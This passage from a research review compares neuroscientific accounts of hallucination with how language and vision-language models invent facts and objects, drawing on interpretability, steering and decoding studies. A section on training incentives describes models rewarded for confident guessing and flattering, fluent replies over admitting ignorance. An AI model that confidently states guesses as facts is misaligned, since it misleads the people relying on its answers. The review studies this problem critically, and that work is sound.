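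Many different faults can make a network hallucinate, so a simulation is better evidence when it predicts something its builders had not already observed. Hoffman and McGlashan predicted from their network that patients who hear voices would miss more real words than other patients, and Benrimoh and colleagues report that an experiment confirmed this. The result favours a fault in speech perception over a monitor that is merely too ready to accept inner speech as real. Pruning is not the only fault that fits the result, however, because low sensory precision also made the simulated person in the conversation model miss real sounds.

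The time course may be more revealing. In the model of Charles Bonnet syndrome, hallucinations begin only after a delay because the units need time to adapt, whereas in the birdsong and conversation models, a change in precision has its full effect at once. If a person's visions began within minutes of losing sight, slow changes in excitability could not explain them.

### Models with a discriminator

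Gershman notes that Bayesian models do not usually include a specialised reality monitor. Zareh, Manshaei and Zahabi (2021), in *Modeling the Hallucinating Brain*, applied Gershman's generator and discriminator to visual hallucinations. In their account, the visual and parietal areas at the back of the brain act as the generator, and the prefrontal cortex and inferior frontal gyrus act as the discriminator. Abnormal levels of dopamine and other chemical messengers would stop the discriminator from separating the imagined from the real.

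This model has a separate monitor, but Zareh and colleagues did not train a network or damage one, and they leave the question of how to evaluate the model to future work. In their model both parts are faulty, since the visual areas send on imperfect data and the frontal areas misjudge them. An overweighted expectation could make the data imperfect, so the proposal doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

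*Beyond the reducing valve* goes further by attributing different hallucinations to different faults. It adds a classifier, which identifies what is in an image, to the generator and the discriminator. Psychedelic visions occur when the generator no longer models natural images well. The visions of Parkinson's disease occur when a strong generator produces the wrong object, and the voices of schizophrenia occur when the discriminator's threshold is too low.

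Earlier simulations support part of this scheme. When researchers repeatedly adjusted an image to excite a classifier more strongly, they got dreamlike patterns without a generator and realistic pictures with one. Patients' ratings of their hallucinations matched the corresponding simulations well. But the simulations used the discriminator only to train the generator. The paper proposes an experiment in which people judge whether the pictures are real, and differences in how vividly they can imagine things stand in for differences in the discriminator's threshold. The paper also lists the generator's state in schizophrenia as "variable (debated)", so evidence that patients overweight their expectations would not refute its account.

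The model in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* has a working discriminator. It learns to produce one output for external activity during waking and the opposite output for activity the network generates itself during simulated REM sleep. But the paper presents the effects of damaging the discriminator only as a prediction about patients.

A brief search of work published up to late 2026 found no simulation that damages both a discriminator and a precision setting in the same network. The necessary parts already exist in separate networks. Bredenberg and colleagues' network has an adjustable balance between input and expectation, and the dreaming network has a discriminator.

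## Do language models invent facts because a check on their knowledge fails?

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the same question uses the obscure name Michael Batkin, the response is an apology that it cannot find a record of such a sports figure. Nobody built a discriminator into this model, but training seems to have produced something with a similar function. If this check sometimes fails to block an answer that it should have blocked, an invented fact could be a failure of monitoring.

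### Declining by default

Language models learn to predict text before they learn to act as assistants, and a text predictor has no reason to decline a question. When researchers at Anthropic gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. A sentence like that usually ends with a sport, so the model supplied a plausible one. Further training then teaches the model to say so when it lacks an answer. ("Refusal" here means only a reply of this kind.)

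In 2025 the Anthropic researchers proposed a circuit that could produce these refusals. They described it in terms of features, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which make the model apologise and decline by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply. On this proposal, an invented fact comes from false recognition. The name is familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model has not stored the particular fact, so it guesses.

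### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signs of such a check in Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped all other entities.

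To look inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j(x)$ is how active that direction is in this state, and $b$ is a constant. Training forces almost all $a_j$ to zero, so each direction that remains active tends to have a recognisable meaning.

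Ferrando and his co-authors compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names, then picked the directions that best separated the two across all four kinds of entity. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

They then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer nearly all of them. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model made up details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

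They also tried weight orthogonalisation, which is a form of ablation. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state, they subtracted the part that points along the unknown-entity direction $d$ (a row of numbers with length 1):

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Afterwards, no part of the network could write along that direction, and the model refused much less often. The dictionary came from the model before its chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing familiarity signal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

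### A false recognition caught in the act

The Anthropic researchers studied Haiku with the method described in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable approximation and traces the steps that lead to an answer. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Michael Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

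The researchers also traced an error they had not caused. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to name one. When Haiku was asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, those features were inactive and it declined from the start.

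The Karpathy case is good evidence for false recognition, because the suspected fault was present in a natural error and removing it stopped the error. But it is a single case, and a strong enough push towards refusal can stop any answer, true or false. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, which counts against the proposal. The interventions that did work often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

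### Pushing a small model towards refusal and away from it

Kazei examined the same choice between declining and guessing in more detail, though in much smaller models. Many tests compare easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended. In these tests nearly all the wrong answers concern recent events, so a probe that seems to detect errors may only be detecting dates. Kazei's set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema therefore covers 143 well-known facts, 488 later events and 153 *obscure* older facts. The obscure facts were probably in the training data, but the model was likely to get them wrong. One of them is that Rod Steiger won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, but when asked, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named somebody else.

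Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events.

To find out what the hidden state added, Kazei trained four classifiers without access to it. One used the words of the question and another used simple numerical features of the text. The other two also received the question's subject area, and one of these received the question's group, out of three, as well. A probe of the hidden state, taken before the first word of the reply, beat the best of these classifiers at telling refusals from wrong answers. Its margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. The margin for predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was just 2.4 points. Qwen's hidden state therefore helps predict whether the model will decline to answer, but adds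 little to predictions of whether its answer will be wrong.

Kazei then steered Qwen3-1.7B by pushing its hidden state once, at the end of the question, using 30 questions of each kind. The table lists the size of each push as a multiple of the hidden state's size.

| Original reply | What the table counts | 1.2 away from refusal | No push | 0.9 towards refusal | 1.8 towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
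| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Ends as a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Ends as a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct | Ends as a correct answer | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing the model towards refusal made almost every wrong answer open like a refusal, typically with "As of...", but in about two thirds of cases the model still went on to give an answer. Pushing it the opposite way turned most refusals into confabulations and hardly any into correct answers, so the model had rarely been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

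Pushing the model away from refusal left its correct answers intact, but this is an easy test because the model was not about to decline those questions. The last column is more informative, since every reply there opened like a refusal and about half still gave the right fact. The knowledge can therefore remain when the gate changes, as the monitoring account requires.

It is less clear that this gate is a monitor. When Kazei forced the model to begin with a refusal phrase without changing its hidden state, about a third of the wrong answers again became refusals. The direction seems to control the opening words, and the rest of the reply follows from the text already written. A model that writes "As of 2024" and then invents the fact has changed its phrasing without reassessing what it knows.

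In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random pushes of the same size. A much larger push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals.

Qwen3-1.7B also reverses the default that the Anthropic researchers described. It tries to answer by default, and a recent date appears to be the main thing that stops it. Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found several associated with refusals but none that marks confabulation in general. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, so it seems closer to Haiku. The default-refusal circuit therefore seems to result from how a particular company trained its model, and confabulation in Qwen can be explained without false recognition.

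Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict Kazei in *HalluSAE*, which reports that a few features account for most of the internal difference between true and hallucinated answers in Gemma 2 9B. But they chose their 100 features by how strongly each one favoured the wrong word over the right one. Features chosen this way may represent the content of particular errors rather than a general signal that the model is guessing. They used the features to detect errors and did not test the effect of changing them.

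### Recognition that never becomes refusal

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a much larger effect in Gemma-4-12B, a newer and bigger model. The questions were about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Brzezinka took the average difference between the hidden states for well-known names and for the rest, and steered along that direction while the model wrote its answers. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Steering in random directions with the same strength never produced a refusal and often reduced the text to nonsense.

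These results show that a false signal of familiarity *can* make Gemma-4 confabulate, but finding out whether it usually does requires studying the model without steering. If false recognition were the usual cause, the unfamiliar athletes whose biographies the model invented should have had higher familiarity scores than those it declined to discuss. Brzezinka found no clear difference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the familiarity score separated the two groups at about 0.6, and the uncertainty range included 0.5. Activity in later layers separated them almost perfectly, at 0.96 to 0.98. In this small sample, many of the failures therefore seem to arise after recognition, in whatever process turns unfamiliarity into a refusal.

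Other models recognise unfamiliar names but answer anyway. Brzezinka tested the largest model from each of three other families, Qwen3 and the Polish-adapted Bielik and PLLuM. In all three, a probe could tell real names from invented ones, with scores of 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling may explain part of this, since a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79. None of the three models declined once in 1,600 answers. The models apparently have no monitor that uses the information the probe found, so it is misleading to say that their monitoring *failed*.

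Even in Gemma-4, familiarity only partly determines whether the model declines to answer. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities, which looks more like caution about biographies than a test of knowledge.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones without error. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering along the average difference between the two kinds of question even made the model refuse less often.

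They also claim a double dissociation between detecting an unknown entity and acting on that detection. In four models, the detection direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction. Gemma detects invented entities and usually answers questions about them anyway, while Llama 3.2 1B declines to answer despite having nearly the same geometry. But this compares two undamaged models, whereas a double dissociation requires interventions that each impair one function and spare the other. Llama also declined only the questions about invented things, so some detection signal must influence its refusals.

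The angle is weak evidence because both directions come from short, hand-picked lists of words. The word "It", for instance, counts as a sign of uncertainty in one list and a sign of compliance in the other. The gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does is more convincing.

A partial repair supports this interpretation. Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and used the rotated direction to steer the model. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, while the steering caused a false alarm on only one of 55 real questions. The method had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

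### The gate at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues steered the network with changes about twice the size of its hidden state, large enough to put it into an unnatural state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested the same features at values that occur on ordinary questions. The original steering still raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Setting the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value raised them by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

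Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions. They put the value from a question about an unknown entity into a question about a known one and measured how much of the normal difference in refusals appeared:

$$\text{share installed} = \frac{\text{refusal rate after the swap} - \text{refusal rate before it}}{\text{normal difference in refusal rates}}$$

The reverse swap creates false recognition artificially by putting a "known" value into a question about an unknown entity. The share of the difference that disappears shows how far false recognition alone can produce an invented answer. Che and Li tested a broader direction in each model as well as the single features. This direction is the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown entities.

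| What they swapped | Share installed by an "unknown" value | Share removed by a "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The features are useful for steering Gemma, but there is little evidence that it normally relies on either one.

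The broader directions have larger effects, but these differ between the two models. In Llama, swapping in a normal "unknown" value made the model decline questions about entities it knows almost as often as questions about entities it doesn't. This is some of the best evidence for a gate, because the swap used only values that the model reaches by itself. But a false "known" value removed just 7% of the difference in refusal rates, or about 3 percentage points, so something else in Llama kept most of the refusals going. In Gemma 2 2B, the false "known" value removed 61% of the difference, or about 17 points. False recognition at this point in the network could therefore explain a fair number of Gemma's inventions but few of Llama's.

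### A check on knowledge, not on source

Even if such a gate exists and sometimes fails, it would differ from reality monitoring as psychologists describe it. Johnson and Raye's process distinguishes memories that came from the world from those that came from imagination, while the gate estimates whether the model is likely to have an answer. Haiku's true answer about Michael Jordan and its false one about Karpathy both came from inside the model, so even a perfect record of their origins would not have shown which was false. The gate is closer to a person's feeling that a name is familiar before remembering anything about the person it belongs to.

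The gate also acts too early to be a monitor of the kind Michel describes, which labels a representation that already exists. The model recognizes the name before it has produced any answer to judge, so the check can pass Karpathy's name but cannot reject the wrong paper. Ferrando and colleagues did find a feature in an older Gemma model that comes closer to assessing the answer. It responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and its activity just before the reply could distinguish upcoming wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73. The model had answered all of these questions, so this activity was not enough to stop it from answering.

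Evidence from Gemma 2 also makes it hard to treat the gate as separate from the knowledge it guards. Certain attention heads in the model fetch facts about an entity by attending to its name. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the model knew the entity, and that adding the known-entity direction increased it. The model might therefore decline to answer because it cannot fetch the fact, not because a monitor has rejected it. Adding one of these directions changes both the monitor's label and the content, whereas in the toy network with two faults the label could change while the content stayed the same.

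An experiment with alternative names suggests that the known-entity feature's effect on retrieval may depend on how strongly the feature is changed. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about entities using either a common name or a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The feature therefore did not control access to the facts at its natural strength. This gives only limited support for a separate monitor, because the feature hardly controlled refusals at that strength either.

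Misweighted precision does not explain these errors any better. If a question passes the gate and the model lacks the fact, the model still expects a certain kind of answer, such as the name of a sport, but it has no evidence for that expectation to outweigh. The precision account would fit better if the model had stored the right fact and a more common answer had overridden it.

### Trained to guess

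Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training first makes false statements statistically unavoidable and then rewards the model for guessing. Their explanation of invented facts does not refer to any internal check.

Their argument about early training compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors, and treat the model as judging a statement true if it assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

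$$\text{error rate of generated text} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of true statements}}{\text{number of errors}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which they argue is small after early training. For a person's birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. If nothing in the training data helps the model pick out the right date, it will fail nearly half the test, and nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong. They also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

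Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that systems trained on human ratings inherit people's preference for confident, fluent replies.

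OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* shows that models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. If o4-mini had declined that many questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% of all the questions correctly. The newer model therefore seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, which requires some usable signal of what it knows.

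Training incentives and a faulty gate are compatible explanations, because the incentives could explain how a model came to guess and the gate what happens inside it when it guesses. Training that rewards guessing could produce a gate with a low criterion, or a model that never develops a gate at all. The absence of refusals in Brzezinka's three model families fits the second possibility. Training can also improve the check. On general trivia questions, Kazei's probe of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers 21 to 25 points better than the question alone did, compared with 4 to 10 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model did little better than the small one. Kazei points to a stage in Llama's training that teaches it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

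The incentive explanation makes the monitoring hypothesis easier to test. If rewards for guessing have only lowered the model's criterion for answering, its familiarity signals should still be accurate, and retraining it with a penalty for wrong answers should remove most of its invented facts. If false recognition is the main cause, the same penalty should leave errors like the one about Karpathy, concentrated on names the model recognises but knows too little about.

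## Do models report what is not in their input because expectations outweigh it?

The precision account should do better when a model is given a photograph or a document than when it is asked only about an obscure person, because the photograph or document gives it evidence that the question alone does not. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) applies the account to machines in almost the same terms as to people. Luthra doesn't test this claim, but other researchers have tested parts of it in two situations. In one, a vision-language model names an object that usually appears in such scenes but is missing from the picture. In the other, a language model reads a document but still gives a different answer that it learned in training.

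### Objects that usually go together

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns a picture into a series of image tokens, and a language model reads those tokens together with the user's words. When the model names an object that is not in the picture, researchers call this an object hallucination. *Mirage Probes* (2026) names the two usual tests for it. CHAIR, from 2018, compares every object mentioned in a free description with a list of what the picture contains, and measures the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. POPE, from 2023, asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an elephant in the image.

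Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found an invented object in 51.6% of captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that much of this research still uses. The rate was 31.6% for the newer InternVL3.5 and 24.8% for Qwen3-VL.

Models tend to report absent objects that are associated with what is in the picture. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) examined the scores a model gave to objects absent from the picture. Objects that often accompany something in the picture, such as a TV or a laptop, scored higher than the rest. So the model has expectations about scenes, but this result alone doesn't show that they are too strong, because most living rooms contain a television and a good observer would expect one too.

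### Subtracting the prediction made without the image

The simplest way to measure a model's expectation is to take the picture away and run the model again. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It gave the number as "seven", and gave the same answer without the picture. On POPE questions, they measured how much the picture changed the model's predictions, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The difference, which is zero when the distributions are identical, averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly.

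Ren and colleagues conclude that expectations dominate the wrong answers. That is probably true, but a picture with little useful evidence would also have barely changed the predictions, even in a model that weighted it correctly.

Contrastive decoding uses the same comparison to correct the output. For each possible next word the model computes a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. If $\ell_{\text{image}}$ is a word's logit with the picture and $\ell_{\text{text}}$ its logit without, NoLan replaces it with

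$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{image}} - \ell_{\text{text}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model is describing a desk that holds a keyboard and a mug but no mouse. It has written "Next to the keyboard is a", only two words are in contention, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Condition | Logit of "mouse" | Logit of "mug" | Probability of "mouse" |
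|---|---|---|---|
| Without the picture | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| With the picture | 2.5 | 2.1 | 60% |
| After the correction | 2.0 | 3.2 | 23% |

Researchers usually describe this as suppressing the prior. But the formula is equivalent to

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{text}} + (1 + \alpha)(\ell_{\text{image}} - \ell_{\text{text}})$$

so the expectation keeps its full weight, and whatever the picture changed counts $1 + \alpha$ times. In the example, the picture moves the log odds of "mouse" over "mug" from 2 to 0.4, a shift of −1.6, and the correction doubles the shift. Contrastive decoding therefore comes close to turning up the weight on the input, which is what the precision account would prescribe for a model that underweights it.

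The same step does harm if the weight was already right. If the desk did have a mouse, half hidden under some papers, then with the same numbers the step would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous. If the vision encoder had wrongly signalled a mouse and raised the log odds from 2 to 3, the step would raise them further, to 4.

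Earlier methods differ in what they subtract and how much. Visual Contrastive Decoding compares the picture with a distorted copy of it, and M3ID ties the strength of the correction to the length of the text so far. The more elaborate version of NoLan varies $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.6, correcting most where the picture changed the prediction least. This assumes that the model gave such a picture too little weight. But if the picture had little influence because it was blurred, the precision account implies that the correction should be weaker.

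On POPE, NoLan raised accuracy by up to 6.45 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 in Qwen-VL. These gains show that giving the picture more weight helps on this test. They don't show that too little weight caused the errors, because in the toy network with two faults, doubling the input's weight also stopped the hallucination caused by a faulty monitor.

### Turning attention towards the picture

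Other researchers try to raise the weight on the picture inside the model by increasing its heads' attention to image tokens. They usually argue that models attend less to the picture when they write an invented object, but Zohrabi and colleagues found that this difference is mostly an artefact. Attention to the picture falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. At the same position in the caption, LLaVA-1.5 often attended more to the picture for invented objects than for real ones. Models also attend more to the picture when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap largely disappeared.

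*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reports that shifting attention between picture and text changes how much a model hallucinates, and calls attention a causal mechanism for controlling hallucination. Adjusting attention can be an effective way to control hallucination even if low attention isn't the usual cause.

Adjusting a model's attention does not reliably reduce hallucination. When Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI, a 2024 method that adjusts attention throughout the model, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 51.6% to 34.5%. For Shikra, the share fell only from 53.0% to 49.9%, and it rose from 44.2% to 48.0% when the model used another way of choosing words. They also found that interventions of this kind often make captions repetitive or unnatural.

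In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) identified heads whose attention to the picture dropped around invented objects, then selected 32 whose ablation changed the probability of the invented word. They adjusted only those heads, partly by extra training. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%. Both figures would also fall if the model had simply raised its criterion for mentioning any object.

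Zohrabi and colleagues got larger reductions without touching the model's internal states. They trained a separate classifier to judge each object mentioned in a finished caption, then had another language model delete the objects the classifier rejected. This cut the rate from 51.6% to 17.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% in Qwen3-VL, with almost no change in a score that combines false mentions with missed objects.

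An added monitor can therefore stop most object hallucinations, but this gives the monitoring account less support than it might seem. The monitor is a classifier trained on labeled examples, not a repaired version of anything the model had. Much of its success also came from tracking how late an object appears in the caption and how often the caption repeats it. When the classifier didn't use that information, the hallucination rate in LLaVA-1.5 fell only to 37.4%.

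### Heads that carry stored knowledge

If expectation reaches the answer through particular attention heads, a researcher could ablate those heads without disturbing the route that carries information from the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for such heads in five models, using recoloured pictures such as a blue strawberry. They asked the models either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. Patching activity between the two runs identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads.

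Ablating the heads that favoured the source run's answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. These models seem to use the picture by default, and overriding it with stored knowledge seems to take extra machinery. Even without the ablation, models shown a recoloured picture and asked for the usual colour were right only 18% to 56% of the time, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture.

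This result counts against the view that expectation generally outweighs the image. It doesn't rule out that these heads cause hallucinations, because the ablations used only pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly. The ablations therefore don't show whether removing the heads would stop a model from wrongly calling a blue strawberry red. The dissociation is also one-sided, since no comparable ablation removed the picture's influence and spared stored knowledge.

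*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) gave models text that contradicted the picture, and found that some attention heads promote the hallucination and others counteract it.

### A document against a memory

Researchers set up the same conflict in text by asking the model a question without a document, recording its stored answer, and then supplying a passage that gives a different answer. In early versions, they created the passage by swapping one name for another, which often made it implausible.

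Language models usually favor their input over their stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It also describes a study of six language models in which irrelevant passages displaced the trained answer in more than 60% of cases. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so after reading an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. In those cases the models gave their stored knowledge too little weight.

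When a model answers from stored knowledge instead of a document, researchers can often reverse this. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) took attention heads that help a model answer from a document and multiplied their strongest attention score on the document by ten. Models that had been answering from memory then tended to answer from the document. The paper also describes ablating feed-forward layers that contribute to answers from memory by cutting only their direct connection to the output, so the rest of the network still receives its normal input.

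*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same attention head can favour the document in one case and memory in another. Half of the heads that most favoured the document when it contained a swapped name favoured memory when the false passage was coherent. Because their role reverses with the wording of the passage, these heads can't be holding a fixed weight for the prior. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that, in practice, changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

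An ablation can also make a model worse at both recalling stored answers and using the supplied context. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) therefore tracks how often a model with ablated feed-forward layers gives an answer that matches neither the stored answer nor the context. Without that count, a damaged model that no longer gives the stored answer could be mistaken for one that has started to rely on the document.

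### Does the weight follow the reliability of the input?

Attention weights and logit offsets are not precisions, because they need not depend on how reliable the input is. The best test of the precision account is therefore to make an input less reliable and see whether its influence falls by the right amount.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models a picture and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the picture in steps and replaced a growing share of the passage's words at random. They also recorded each model's preference with the question alone, with only the passage and with only the picture, and used these to predict its preference with both:

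$$\text{log odds of the passage's answer} = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the preference from the question alone, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts caused by the passage alone and the picture alone, and the two $\beta$s are fixed weights. The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that followed whichever source was more decisive did much worse. The same weights also worked when they blacked out parts of the picture instead of blurring it.

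So an input's influence falls gradually as the input gets worse. The formula also separates how strong the evidence is from how much weight the model gives it. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave evidence from the passage only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave evidence from the picture. A model could still give the passage's answer, because a passage that states the answer outright is stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret.

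Barua and colleagues also estimated the weight on the prior, $\pi_0$, rather than fixing it at one, as Bayes' rule does. The weight was close to one in three models and 0.53 to 0.66 in Qwen3.5, so there is no sign that these models overweight the prior. But the prior's influence relative to the evidence also depends on the two $\beta$s, and the researchers did not vary the prior independently, so the results might differ with a stronger prior.

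*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares six models with an ideal observer. The models estimated a marker's position on a ruled line from a noisy picture and a sentence giving a range that disagreed slightly with the picture. The researchers used each model's errors with the picture alone to calculate how much weight it should give the picture. All six models gave the picture more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but they adjusted by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount.

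Even that may overstate how much the models blend the picture with the sentence. Between 39% and 78% of answers were the exact midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that gives that midpoint on seven trials out of ten and reads the picture on the other three has an average weight of 0.3 on the picture, even though it never combines the two.

Their second experiment comes closer to object hallucination. They recoloured objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and gradually drained the colour. Then they asked the models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". On clean pictures, the word "banana" lowered the probability of reporting the colour shown by 4 to 9 percentage points. As a proportion of the probability when asked about "the object", this drop was 6% to 12% on clean pictures and 10% to 36% once much of the colour had gone. The proportion grew in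 five of the six models.

A prior should matter more as the evidence gets weaker. To show that it mattered *too much*, the researchers would have needed to know how much it should matter, and their attempt to calculate this failed a calibration check. The prior's influence on clean pictures looks excessive, since the purple was plain to see, but the effect was small.

A false number in the question has a similar effect. According to *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models often repeat a false count of the objects in a picture when the count is slightly wrong, but rely more on the picture as the mismatch grows. Ablating a few attention heads substantially reduced the copying. The shift toward the picture also fits Bayesian combination, because a picture is weaker evidence against a count that is off by one than against one that is far off.

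Other results fit this explanation less well. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested whether nine models relied more on the range of earlier trials when the current picture was blurred. Capable models often did, but GPT-5 Mini combined text and pictures inefficiently despite perfect accuracy from text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a contradictory passage at nearly the same rate whether their stored knowledge was uncertain (97% to 100%) or certain (94% to 99%). A more precise prior should resist the passage more, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear.

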